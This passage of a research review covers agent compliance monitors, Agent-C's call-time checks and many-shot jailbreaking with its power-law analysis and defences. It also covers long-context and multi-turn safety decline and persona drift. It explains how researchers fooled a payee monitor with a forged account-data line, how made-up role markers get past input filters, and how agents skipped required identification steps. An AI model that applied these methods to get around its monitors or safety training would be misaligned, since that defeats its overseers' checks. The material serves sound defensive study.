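*AgentLTL* tests a more direct approach, which is to block the offending call. Its benchmark has twelve workflow templates, such as looping until a total reaches a target, or fetching a list and treating odd and even items differently. The tools do simple arithmetic and have uninformative names such as tool_a, so an agent can succeed only by following the procedure in the prompt. A correct run takes between 2 and 50 tool calls. For each task, a program carries out the procedure correctly and derives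 a set of constraints κᵢ with weights wᵢ from the result. If V is the set of constraints that a trace τ violates, its compliance score is

C(τ) = 1 − (sum of wᵢ over V) / (sum of all wᵢ)

A constraint on the order of the whole sequence has weight 4, one on the order of a pair of calls has weight 3, and one on exact arguments has weight 1. Partial credit like this is useful for training but risky as a measure of safety. The weights in the paper's worked example add up to 46.5, so a run that breaks one constraint of weight 3 still scores 0.94. If that constraint required approval before deletion, an agent could delete a file without approval and still get that score.

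The researchers ran seven open-weight models 360 times in each of three settings. In the baseline, nothing interfered. In the warning setting, the program blocked a call that violated a constraint and explained why, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. In the termination setting, the program also blocked violating calls and ended the run after three violations of the same constraint.

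| Model | Compliance: baseline | Compliance: warning | Compliance: termination | Correct: baseline | Correct: warning | Correct: termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
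| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Warnings raised compliance in five of the seven models. Most violations seem to have been mistakes that models could correct when warned. After a warning about the order of calls, models repeated the blocked call only about 1 percent of the time. Termination removed the chance to recover, and any steps the model had not reached counted as missing. Of the three settings, termination produced the lowest compliance in three models (four according to the paper's text, but three according to its figures), and it reduced the share of correct answers in all seven.

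Warnings had a much less favourable effect on correct answers. The average rose by about 2 percentage points, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved a great deal. The other five models got worse. The clearest case is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which without interference answered 94.4 percent of tasks correctly while passing only 15.3 percent of the checks on overall order. The researchers attribute many ordering violations to shortcuts, such as making calls in parallel that the procedure puts in sequence. With arithmetic tools, such shortcuts often do no damage, so blocking them mainly disrupted a model that was getting the right answers. Other violations, such as asking for approval after deleting a file, can do harm. The benchmark measures how well models follow a procedure and doesn't distinguish harmful deviations from harmless ones.

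*AgentLTL* also uses the compliance score to fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 short tasks. Half of the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the correct answer and a quarter from similarity to the correct trace. On workflow patterns left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7 to 46.2 percent and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. On familiar patterns with unfamiliar tool names, correct answers rose from 23.1 to 61.5 percent, which suggests that the model had learned more than the names. On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, but the fine-tuned model still solved none of the tasks that combined nested loops with branching. Because the reward had three parts, the gains can't all be credited to the compliance score.

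### Checking a call while the model writes it

Kamath and colleagues run the check even earlier, while the model is writing the tool call. Their system, Agent-C, parses the text so far, looks up any facts it needs in the tools' databases and uses a solver to check whether the trace would still comply if the call were added. If it wouldn't, Agent-C goes back and samples a different continuation, making the rejected one less likely. This repeats until the model produces a compliant call or reaches a retry limit. Agent-C can regenerate a single argument with open-weight models, but it has to resample the whole call with commercial models because their providers do not reveal the probability of every possible token.

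The tests use τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with a simulated shop and airline. In one case, a customer asks to return a digital camera and gives an order number. Under DynaGuard, which uses a language model to check the agent's output against a written policy, the agent opened the order and disclosed its details without identifying the customer. Agent-C rejected the call to open the order and steered the agent towards identifying the customer first.

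Without protection, agents built on open-weight models complied with the rules 37.8 percent of the time on average. DynaGuard raised this to 73.8 percent, AgentSpec to 82.3 percent, and Agent-C to 100 percent. AgentSpec is an earlier system in which developers write rules that a program checks before an agent acts. According to Kamath and colleagues, it cannot express conditions on the data behind the tools, such as who owns an order, and the identification rule requires such a condition.

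The 100 percent follows from the design, because a call that fails the check never runs. Agents also completed more tasks, which was less predictable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent and GPT-5 from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. These figures count only tasks completed in compliance with the policy, so they exclude any that an unprotected agent finished by breaking a rule.

Blocking does not always work this well. Dantas and colleagues describe another study on τ-bench in which a guard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers call this loss the "verifier tax" and note that the finding rests on one study. Agent-C may do better because it steers the model to a permitted call instead of only refusing the forbidden one, but the two studies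 used different kinds of checks, so comparing them doesn't establish the cause.

### From a written policy to a formula

Agent-C's perfect score measures compliance with the formulas, which can differ from the policies behind them, as in the refund rule that accepted any gift card. Writing formulas by hand takes expertise, so developers would like language models to do it, but evidence on how well this works is limited.

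The 24.8 to 34.2 percent rate of correct translations that Dantas and colleagues report is for PDDL, where a translation has to model a whole planning problem, including what each action requires and changes. The approval rule is one line, so models may translate rules of that kind much more accurately. The review does include five papers on translating ordinary language into temporal logic. Three of them came up again when three of the reviewers later repeated the screening, and all three reviewers judged that these papers did not meet the review's criteria, because they involve no agent that makes plans. The reviewers kept the papers and disclosed the problem. They also gave seven of the review's nine main claims the lowest available certainty rating.

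Kamath and colleagues are more optimistic and report that frontier models can translate English policies into Agent-C's rule language, which is built around relations such as "before" and "after" and is closer than PDDL to how people write policies. The results for TRAC and *AgentLTL* don't show whether models can do this translation. The TRAC researchers wrote their formulas by hand or compiled them from an existing formal source, and the constraints in *AgentLTL* came from a program that already encoded the correct procedure, which a company that wants to monitor its own agent doesn't have.

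Incorrect translations are hard to notice because they are usually well formed. Dantas and colleagues describe high syntactic validity combined with low semantic correctness, so software will run a formula that means the wrong thing. Small additions are especially easy to miss. In one of the patterns that Alamdari and colleagues gave to judges, the informal English version says that after a square appears, no fox should appear until a circle does. The formula also requires a circle to appear eventually, the same flaw as in the first attempt at the limit rule. A judge who correctly followed the English would therefore accept a log with a square, no fox and no circle, even though that log violates the formula.

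One safeguard is to write a few short traces that should pass and a few that should fail, and test the formula on them before using it. For the limit rule, a trace in which the user never lifts the limit and the assistant never exceeds it would expose the mistake.

### Logs that record no approvals

A correct formula is of little use if the log lacks the events it refers to. Kekatos and colleagues replayed existing benchmark logs through a formal monitor, without running any agent. Most of the logs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in emails, web pages and other content that an agent reads. Others came from STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which a series of individually harmless tool calls leads to a harmful one.

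The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of action: deleting things, switching off protections, spending money, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings. On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks, or 70.1 percent. On STAC, they flagged 71.8 percent of the harmful final steps. They also flagged 36 of 123 benign AgentDojo runs, or 29.3 percent. The researchers conclude that the rules could help select runs for human review but shouldn't block actions automatically.

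The false alarms occurred because the AgentDojo logs contain no approvals. The rule "no payment without an earlier approval" therefore flags every payment, and a list of suspicious words in tool names would have given the same results. In the banking tasks, where nearly everyone has a legitimate reason to move money, the five rules together flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of benign runs.

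Better record-keeping alone would not have fixed this. Each AgentDojo run contains exactly one user message, which sets the task, so the user cannot approve anything the agent proposes. STAC conversations have several user messages, but only 3 of the 483 conversations contain an approval before the harmful step. By contrast, Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 logs from τ-bench, where the policy requires the agent to get confirmation before changing anything, and found that the user gave permission before such a change in 52.5 percent of them. But these logs contain no labeled attacks, so they cannot be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch. A benchmark with both attacks and real opportunities for approval would be a much better test of the approval rule.

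None of the attack logs had real timestamps either, so the researchers could test rules with deadlines only on logs they wrote themselves. They propose that each event in a log should record twelve fields:

- the time, the session and who acted;
- the tool, the action, the object and the recipient;
- the source of the information and how far that source is trusted;
- the identifier of any approval;
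- the state before and after the action.

The program around an agent can easily record most of these. The approval identifier is easy to record only if the user approves by pressing a button next to a specific item. If the user types the approval as free text, a labeler has to interpret it, which reintroduces labeling errors.

The study also had a labeling error. The monitor recognised approvals by looking for certain strings in tool names, and one of these, "ack" (short for "acknowledge"), also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. After the researchers corrected this and a similar error, detection rose from 61.6 to 70.1 percent and false alarms fell from 31.7 to 29.3 percent. They then tried four ways of sorting tools into categories. Detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0 to 79.9 percent and false alarms from 26.0 to 43.9 percent, so the results depend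 considerably on how tools are categorised before any temporal logic is applied.

### Falsified provenance

AgentDojo logs do contain information about where account numbers came from, so a rough version of the payee rule can be tested. An agent might read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money in both a legitimate run and an attacked one, but the legitimate payment goes to a supplier in the transaction history, while the account number in the attacked run appears only in the text of an email. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags a payment only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in structured account data.

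The refined rule nearly halved false alarms on the banking tasks, while detection fell by about 9 percentage points. GPT-4o had only 25 benign banking runs, but the pattern held across the other models in the benchmark. In 700 benign runs, the refined rule changed 75 verdicts, each time removing a false alarm.

The researchers then attacked their own monitor by inserting one line into each flagged run. The line named the attacker's account and looked like an entry in the account data. In 94 percent of the runs, this made the monitor treat the attacker as a known payee. The line affected only the monitor, which accepted any text in the right format as account data. Mentioning the account in an ordinary sentence had no effect.

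The repair ties each piece of information to its source. A payee counts as known only if the name or number appears in the response to a lookup that the agent itself made. The inserted line was not part of any such response, so it could no longer make a payee count as known.

| Rule for bank payments | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Flagged runs that the inserted line clears |
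|---|---|---|---|
| Any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% | not applicable |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| Same, with provenance bound to a lookup | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |

Without the inserted line, the last two rules give identical results. A developer who tested them only on ordinary logs and existing attacks would have no reason to prefer the safer one.

The researchers limit their claim to the attacks they tried, and note that an attacker who can forge a lookup or compromise the tool could still succeed. A simpler attack may also work, because past senders count as known payees and a stranger could enter the genuine transaction history by sending the user one cent. The researchers also propose that a trusted contact must predate the session and that a new payee must be explicitly confirmed, which would help against this attack. The second rule would have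 caught the false account number that the assistant saved three weeks before the payment. The existing logs lack the fields needed to test either proposal.

### Unwritten rules and rules about meaning

A monitor can check only the rules that someone has written. Nearly all of the STAC attacks that the five rules missed ended in an action outside the categories the rules covered, such as editing a spam filter, changing a calendar entry or adding text to an existing file. Each of these actions can be harmful and would be easy to cover with another rule, but someone has to think of that rule first. An LLM judge can answer open questions, such as whether anything in the log would have upset the user, so it is useful for finding harms that no rule covers yet. If the judge finds the edited spam filter, a developer can write a rule that catches every later case. The four studies of monitors do not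 measure how often judges find such harms.

Other rules can't be expressed as an order of tool calls. Kekatos and colleagues also replayed R-Judge, a set of 571 labeled agent records in which many of the unsafe cases involve misinformation, bad advice or breaches of privacy. Their rules flagged only 23.6 percent of the unsafe records and 16.3 percent of the safe ones. About 29 percent of the STAC cases also depend on what a text says. An email with dangerous medical advice produces the same entry in a log of tool calls as an email with good advice, so a person or a language model has to read the email.

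*AgentLTL* allows a direct comparison between a formal rule and an LLM judge on a requirement that is partly about form and partly about meaning. Agents answered questions about where functions and classes are defined in 16 software projects. The formal rule required every file name and identifier in the answer to appear in a file that the agent had opened. The LLM judge decided whether the log supported every factual claim in the answer. Across 1,917 logs, 20.9 percent of answers passed the formal rule and only 6.4 percent passed the judge. The two checks agreed on 77.6 percent of the logs, but mostly because both rejected the majority of answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

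The formal rule accepts too much, because an answer can use names from the right files and still make a false statement about them. An agent that says it doesn't know also passes, because its answer contains no names to check. The judge is not an established standard either, because the researchers did not compare its verdicts with people's. The formal rule is still useful as a first check that takes little compute. If an agent names a file that it never opened, a program can report this with certainty. The judge then only has to assess the remaining answers.

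## Experiments that fill the context with examples or long text

To test whether a long history makes an agent more likely to break a rule, researchers write the history themselves. They keep the final request the same, change only the surrounding text, and compare the replies. If the replies differ by more than chance would explain, the change in the text caused the difference. A monitor cannot establish this because it only checks a log that already exists. However, these experiments cannot show how often real histories resemble the written ones.

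Most of these experiments test the rule that a model must not help with a harmful request. A checker can detect a violation from one reply, so the rule isn't history-dependent in the sense defined earlier. But the chance that a model breaks it can still depend on the history.

### Harmful examples in the prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word, the model usually supplies the French. The model's parameters do not change, so the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context.

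Anil, Durmus and colleagues showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that the same ability can undo safety training. They used a model without such training to write hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, formatted these as an earlier conversation, and sent them with a new harmful request in a single prompt. Most of the tests used Anthropic's Claude 2.0, which had not written any of the replies attributed to it. The table shows how often it gave a harmful reply to the new request.

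| Invented exchanges | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A tester who stopped at eight examples would have found almost no compliance, but compliance rates were still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens, the length of the longest prompts in the study. The examples could also affect the model's behavior on topics they didn't cover. A mix of examples from every category except deception made the model comply with requests for deception, though examples about discrimination alone did not.

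An ordinary conversation is unlikely to look like this. To produce 205 harmful replies itself, the model would have had to comply from the start, when it refused nearly every such request. Developers who call a model directly can write the assistant's side of the history, but Anil and colleagues note that chat products such as ChatGPT do not allow this. The table therefore measures what an attacker could achieve at the time, not drift in live conversations, where the model's own replies make up the history.

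### A power law for harmful replies

Anil and colleagues also recorded the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful reply. This reveals a trend even when the reply is too unlikely to turn up in a sample. The results fit a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability of the harmful reply, and E is the average over many requests and sets of examples. The left side is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is 0 if the model is certain to give the reply and grows as the reply becomes less likely. The number of examples is n. C sets the height of the curve, the exponent α sets how quickly further examples lower it, and K is the level the curve approaches as n grows.

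If K is 0, taking logarithms gives a straight line:

log NLL = log C − α·log n

The intercept, log C, describes how well the model resists before the examples accumulate. The slope, −α, describes how fast it learns from them.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fitted such lines to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They averaged the NLL over the tokens of each reply. After they had trained the model to resist such prompts and filtered its input, the line for one set of harmful requests was

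log NLL = 0.10 − 0.013·log₂ n

At 48 examples this gives 0.10 − 0.013 × 5.58 ≈ 0.03, which matches the measured value. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful replies begin to appear on this set when the NLL falls to about 1, where its logarithm is 0. The line reaches 0 when log₂ n = 0.10 / 0.013 ≈ 7.7, or at about 207 examples. They round this up to 2⁸, or 256, which would take about 32,000 tokens.

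With the filter but without the training, the line was 0.05 − 0.022·log₂ n, which reaches 0 at about 5 examples. Raising the intercept to 0.10 without changing the slope would move that point to about 23 examples. The flatter slope accounts for the rest of the increase to 207.

The threshold of 1 is only a rough guide. At 48 examples the untrained model with filtered input was already slightly below it, yet two LLM judges rated 99 percent of its replies as appropriate.

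### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues tracked the intercept and the exponent during safety training. Both supervised training and reinforcement learning raised the intercept, but neither reduced the exponent. The model became safer when the prompt contained few examples, but it still learned from additional ones as fast as before. They then trained the model on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten invented exchanges followed by a harmless reply. In tests with up to 30 exchanges, the exponent had again barely changed.

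This matters because context windows keep growing. With the slope fixed at −0.022, raising the intercept by 0.022 doubles the number of examples an attacker needs, which the attacker can supply by doubling the length of the prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that an example takes about 125 tokens, so a million-token window holds about 8,000. A model that fails at 23 examples, or at 207, is not safe in such a window. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept may be enough for models with a limited context, but they found that other kinds of jailbreak can lower the intercept again.

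Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples and were no safer than smaller ones. In-context learning on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, also followed power laws, so the researchers expected it would be hard to suppress harmful in-context learning without damaging the useful kind.

The most effective defence the researchers tested left the model unchanged and put a warning before and after the user's text. With 205 examples in the context, this cut harmful replies from 61 to 2 percent, whereas adding examples of refusals cut them only to 54 percent. They did not measure how the warnings affected ordinary use.

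Long contexts may also change what a model learns in training. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned small models with relevant documents in the context. The models came to depend more on such documents and were more easily misled by false ones. The study did not test safety behaviour.

### Flattening the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery did change the slope. They fine-tuned Llama on about 4,000 prompts. Some contained 8 to 65 invented exchanges in which the assistant either answered harmful questions or insulted the user, followed by a final refusal or polite reply. The others were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence tasks, which the researchers included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

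They also tested an input filter that removes the special markers showing whether the user or the assistant is speaking. An attacker can get around it by making up markers, so half of the training prompts with invented exchanges used made-up markers. The table shows the share of replies to the longest prompts (up to 48 examples) that the two judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, rated as appropriate.

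| Test set | No defence | Filter only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests A (same source as training) | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful requests B (new source) | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests C (new source) | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Insults (same source as training) | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

After training, the line no longer sloped downward on three of the four sets, so more examples did not make the harmful reply more likely. On set A, the line still sloped downward, but only about half as steeply as with the filter alone.

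Ackerman and Panickssery think that including the made-up markers in their training data is why they succeeded where Anil and colleagues had not. They report that without the markers, the trained model did not generalise beyond its training set. Their training prompts were also longer, with up to 65 invented exchanges instead of 10. But they tested only one small model, within 8,192 tokens, so the curve could turn downward again at longer lengths, although Anil and colleagues saw no such bend with hundreds of examples.

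Training the model to predict the invented harmful replies as well as the safe one at the end flattened the curve very effectively. The researchers rejected this method as too dangerous because the model might learn to produce such replies itself.

In ordinary use, the training's main drawback was its effect on style. The trained model was less likely to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, and just as good at a task that it could learn only from examples in the prompt. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, it scored 7.73, compared with 7.85 before training, a difference well within the margin of error. In long harmless conversations, however, judges that saw both models' replies side by side preferred the untrained model 52 to 59 percent of the time and the trained one only 18 to 23 percent. The trained model used fewer lists and explained less. When the judges saw each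 reply by itself, they found both models' replies equally appropriate.

*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) reports that a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, gave no harmful replies after harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form. The paper concludes that developers have hardened frontier models against such examples. But its prompts contained only a few examples, and Claude 2.0 also resisted prompts that short, so the result doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would respond to hundreds. The paper also reports that a newer method based on completing a pattern still worked on some OpenAI models.

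### Long contexts without harmful examples

A prompt with 205 harmful examples is also very long, and length alone might weaken safety behaviour. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate the two effects in Llama and Qwen models. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful examples, harmless examples, one example repeated many times, or meaningless text. They also varied the length of the examples, so that contexts of the same length held different numbers of them. The rate of harmful replies depended mainly on context length and much less on the number of examples. On the Llama models, harmless examples led to more harmful replies than harmful examples did.

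The researchers suggest that models learn from the examples a general habit of answering any question. This could explain the effect of harmless examples, but not why meaningless prose, which contains no answers to imitate, had a similar effect on some models. Most of the prompts also began with an instruction to misbehave. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. The main comparisons therefore show how length and filler change the effect of a malicious instruction, not that length alone makes models unsafe.

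*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used more natural material, pairing 1,543 risky instructions with related web documents averaging 5,424 words. It tested 16 models, nearly all from 2024, with and without the documents, and every model was less safe with them. The share of safe results fell from 89.9 to 77.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 73.7 to 40.4 percent for GPT-4o and from 74.2 to 13.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

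Part of this drop comes from the scoring. With a document, the researchers ran each case twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both replies were safe. Without a document, there was only one reply. If a model is safe 89.9 percent of the time and its two replies are independent, both will be safe in 80.8 percent of cases, which accounts for most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same calculation gives 54 percent for GPT-4o and 55 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, so their results need another explanation.

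The content of the added text seems to matter as well as its length. In a test on four models, Lu and colleagues compared random words, unrelated documents and related documents of the same length. All four models were least safe with related documents, while random words and unrelated documents had similar effects. When the researchers varied the length, the Llama models became steadily less safe as the context grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. The researchers added passages in order of relevance, so those 500 words were also the most relevant to the harmful topic.

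For each document, the researchers kept the instruction that seemed most likely to cause an unsafe reply, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary users receive one.

Training on long contexts may improve safety. An unrelated project with the same name, *LongSafety* (2024), built LongSafetyBench, a set of ten multiple-choice tasks with contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. After safety fine-tuning on long contexts, open-weight models matched or outperformed commercial ones, although five of the ten tasks also appeared in the training data. Lu and colleagues object that choosing a safe option from a list is different from writing a safe reply.

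More recent models refuse openly harmful requests much more reliably. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 such requests placed in contexts of different lengths. The average safety rate was 100 percent with no added text, 96 percent with 16,000 tokens and 95 percent with 64,000. GPT-5.2 and both Claude models stayed at 100 percent throughout, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 72 and then 55 percent. Without Gemini 3 Flash, the average at 64,000 tokens would have been about 97 percent. The study counts a reply as unsafe only if it completely fulfils the harmful request, so some replies counted as safe may have partly complied.

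### Padding an agent's context

A long context can affect both an agent's ability to carry out a task and its decision whether to refuse it. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools for harmful purposes such as fraud. With random tokens placed after the task description, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80 percent to 10 percent according to the paper's abstract, or to about 40 percent according to its main text. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length.

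Refusal rates alone would be misleading here. Grok 4 Fast refused less often with 200,000 tokens of padding but could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so it did not become more dangerous in this test. GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the additional refusals. In a small share of refused tasks, the agent took some steps before refusing, which refusal rates don't measure.

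Hadeliya and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast with the padding before the task description, and performance then declined more slowly. Both arrangements occur in real use. The long text comes before the task when an assistant receives a new request after weeks of work, and after it when an assistant receives an instruction, such as the 500-euro limit, at the start of a long session and then reads 100,000 tokens of tool results.

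AgentHarm tests whether an agent refuses tasks that are harmful in themselves. A payment of 600 euros to a supplier is an ordinary request, and only the earlier limit forbids it. An agent could refuse every fraudulent task at any context length and still make that payment. To test the limit rule, a researcher would have to set the limit, add harmless text of varying length and then ask for the payment.

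## Simulated conversations of tens to hundreds of turns

In a simulated conversation, the model writes its own replies, unlike in the experiments above, where researchers wrote the whole history in advance. Each reply becomes part of the history for the next. A second language model, the simulated user, plays the human side and pursues a fixed aim, such as obtaining medical advice that the assistant should refuse to give. A classifier or LLM judge scores every reply. Researchers repeat the conversation many times and plot the share of safe replies against the turn number.

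A simulated conversation is closer to real use than a many-shot prompt, but researchers have less control over it. As the conversation grows, the context length, the user's wording and the assistant's earlier replies all change together, so researchers cannot tell from a falling curve which of them caused the fall.

### A user who keeps asking

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the model under test played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled every reply as safe or unsafe. The conversations continued after an unsafe reply, whereas studies of attacks usually stop at the first success, so the results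 could also show whether a model returned to giving safe replies.

Salmani and Lewis number every message separately, starting with the first request at depth 0. The assistant's replies have odd depths and the user's later messages have even ones. Depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply, and depth 101 is its fifty-first, so the longest conversations have 51 turns as turns are counted here.

For short conversations, the researchers built complete trees. At each turn, the model speaking wrote two alternative messages, and the conversation continued from both. By depth 11 this gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 paths. They built ten such trees for each model and request. A complete tree to depth 101 would be too large to build, so for long conversations they sampled single paths, 50 for each of 50 random seeds, or 2,500 per model and request. The table shows the share of safe replies.

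| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply (depth 11) | 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. Between the first and sixth replies, the safe share fell by 39 to 57 percentage points, or roughly 8 to 11 points per reply. Over the next 45 replies, it fell by another 16 to 23 points, or at most about half a point per reply.

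The starting rates are less certain than the later ones because each tree contains only two first replies. Ten trees give 20 first replies per model and request, so 85 percent means 17 safe replies out of 20, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent. Even 62 percent is well above 38 percent, so the decline is not in doubt.

The curve also understates how often conversations go wrong. If 15 percent of replies are safe at the fifty-first turn, then at most 15 percent of conversations stayed safe throughout, and the real share may be much lower. For a rule such as "never help with this request", the share of conversations without a single unsafe reply is more relevant, but the two tables of results do not include it.

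### How far the curve generalises

The three models are small, and stronger ones may hold up better. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 22 models on each turn of 2,345 three-turn conversations about medical ethics in Japanese. Two LLM judges rated each reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. However, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 throughout, and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9. Several models fine-tuned for medicine fell below 4.

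These curves measure something different from those of Salmani and Lewis. In *JMedEthicBench* the user typically starts with a harmless question and ends with an openly harmful one, so scores could fall even for a model that saw each question in isolation. Salmani and Lewis start with the harmful request and keep the aim fixed, which rules out that explanation. But three turns are too few to predict how Claude or GPT-5 would behave on the fifty-first.

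Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that two requests can show that a decline happens but not how common it is. Both requests are also harmful from the start, so the results do not cover rules such as the 500-euro limit.

Relying on one automatic classifier is another weakness. It might label late replies unsafe when they discuss the forbidden topic at length but add nothing dangerous. If such errors become more common as conversations grow, part of the measured decline is an artefact. Human ratings of a sample of early and late replies would show whether this happens, but Salmani and Lewis leave that to future work.

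Finally, each model also played its own user, so every model faced a different opponent and the table can't be used to rank the models. A safety-trained model may be a poor attacker and may lose track of its role as the user over fifty turns. A determined human could get worse replies sooner, or could give up long before the fifty-first turn.

### Milder messages and less safe replies

Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the simulated user's messages. It labeled many of the early messages unsafe. The share labeled safe later rose, and after depth 30 to 40 it stayed near or above 50 percent for most of the conversation. Meanwhile, the assistant's replies kept getting less safe. If each reply depended only on how harmful the latest message looked, the replies should have become safer too.

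The researchers suggest that earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies remain in the context and make further compliance more likely. This fits the evidence that models imitate examples in their prompts. A simpler explanation is that the model's tendency to help stays the same, but a user who has already obtained half of an answer no longer needs to spell out the harmful part. For example, "And for a heavier person?" is harmless by itself, but after ten turns about a dangerous dose, it is a request for another dangerous dose. Salmani and Lewis accept that a user may still pursue the harmful aim indirectly through a message labeled safe.

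The result therefore can't be explained by the user's wording becoming more openly harmful. The history may have weakened the model's refusals, or it may only have supplied the context needed to understand the short messages. A researcher could test this by rewriting a message from turn 40 to state the full request, then sending it with no history, with the real history, and with a history of equal length in which the assistant refused every time. If the real history produced more unsafe replies than the history of refusals, the assistant's earlier concessions would be contributing to those replies.

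In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on role-play conversations. They kept the final request the same and changed what came before it. The model was less likely to comply when they shuffled the earlier exchanges, removed some of them or inserted a refusal. A refusal had the strongest effect when it came late or replaced the opening. This is better evidence that history has an effect of its own, although shuffling a story can also make the final request harder to understand.

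### Drift without an attacker

A model can also drift from its usual character when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in the activations of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text.

The researchers had each model play 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a ghost or a pirate, and answer 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations for each role and did the same for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference

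v = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average activation over all roles)

Projecting a reply's activations onto v gives one number for how assistant-like the model is at that point. Roles like consultant and reviewer score high, while roles like ghost and bard score low.

Three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed in their usual range in coding and writing conversations, but drifted away from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with every combination of tested model and simulated user. The models drifted most when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature, demanded descriptions of inner experience, asked for a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional distress.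 Technical questions and well-defined tasks kept them in their usual range.

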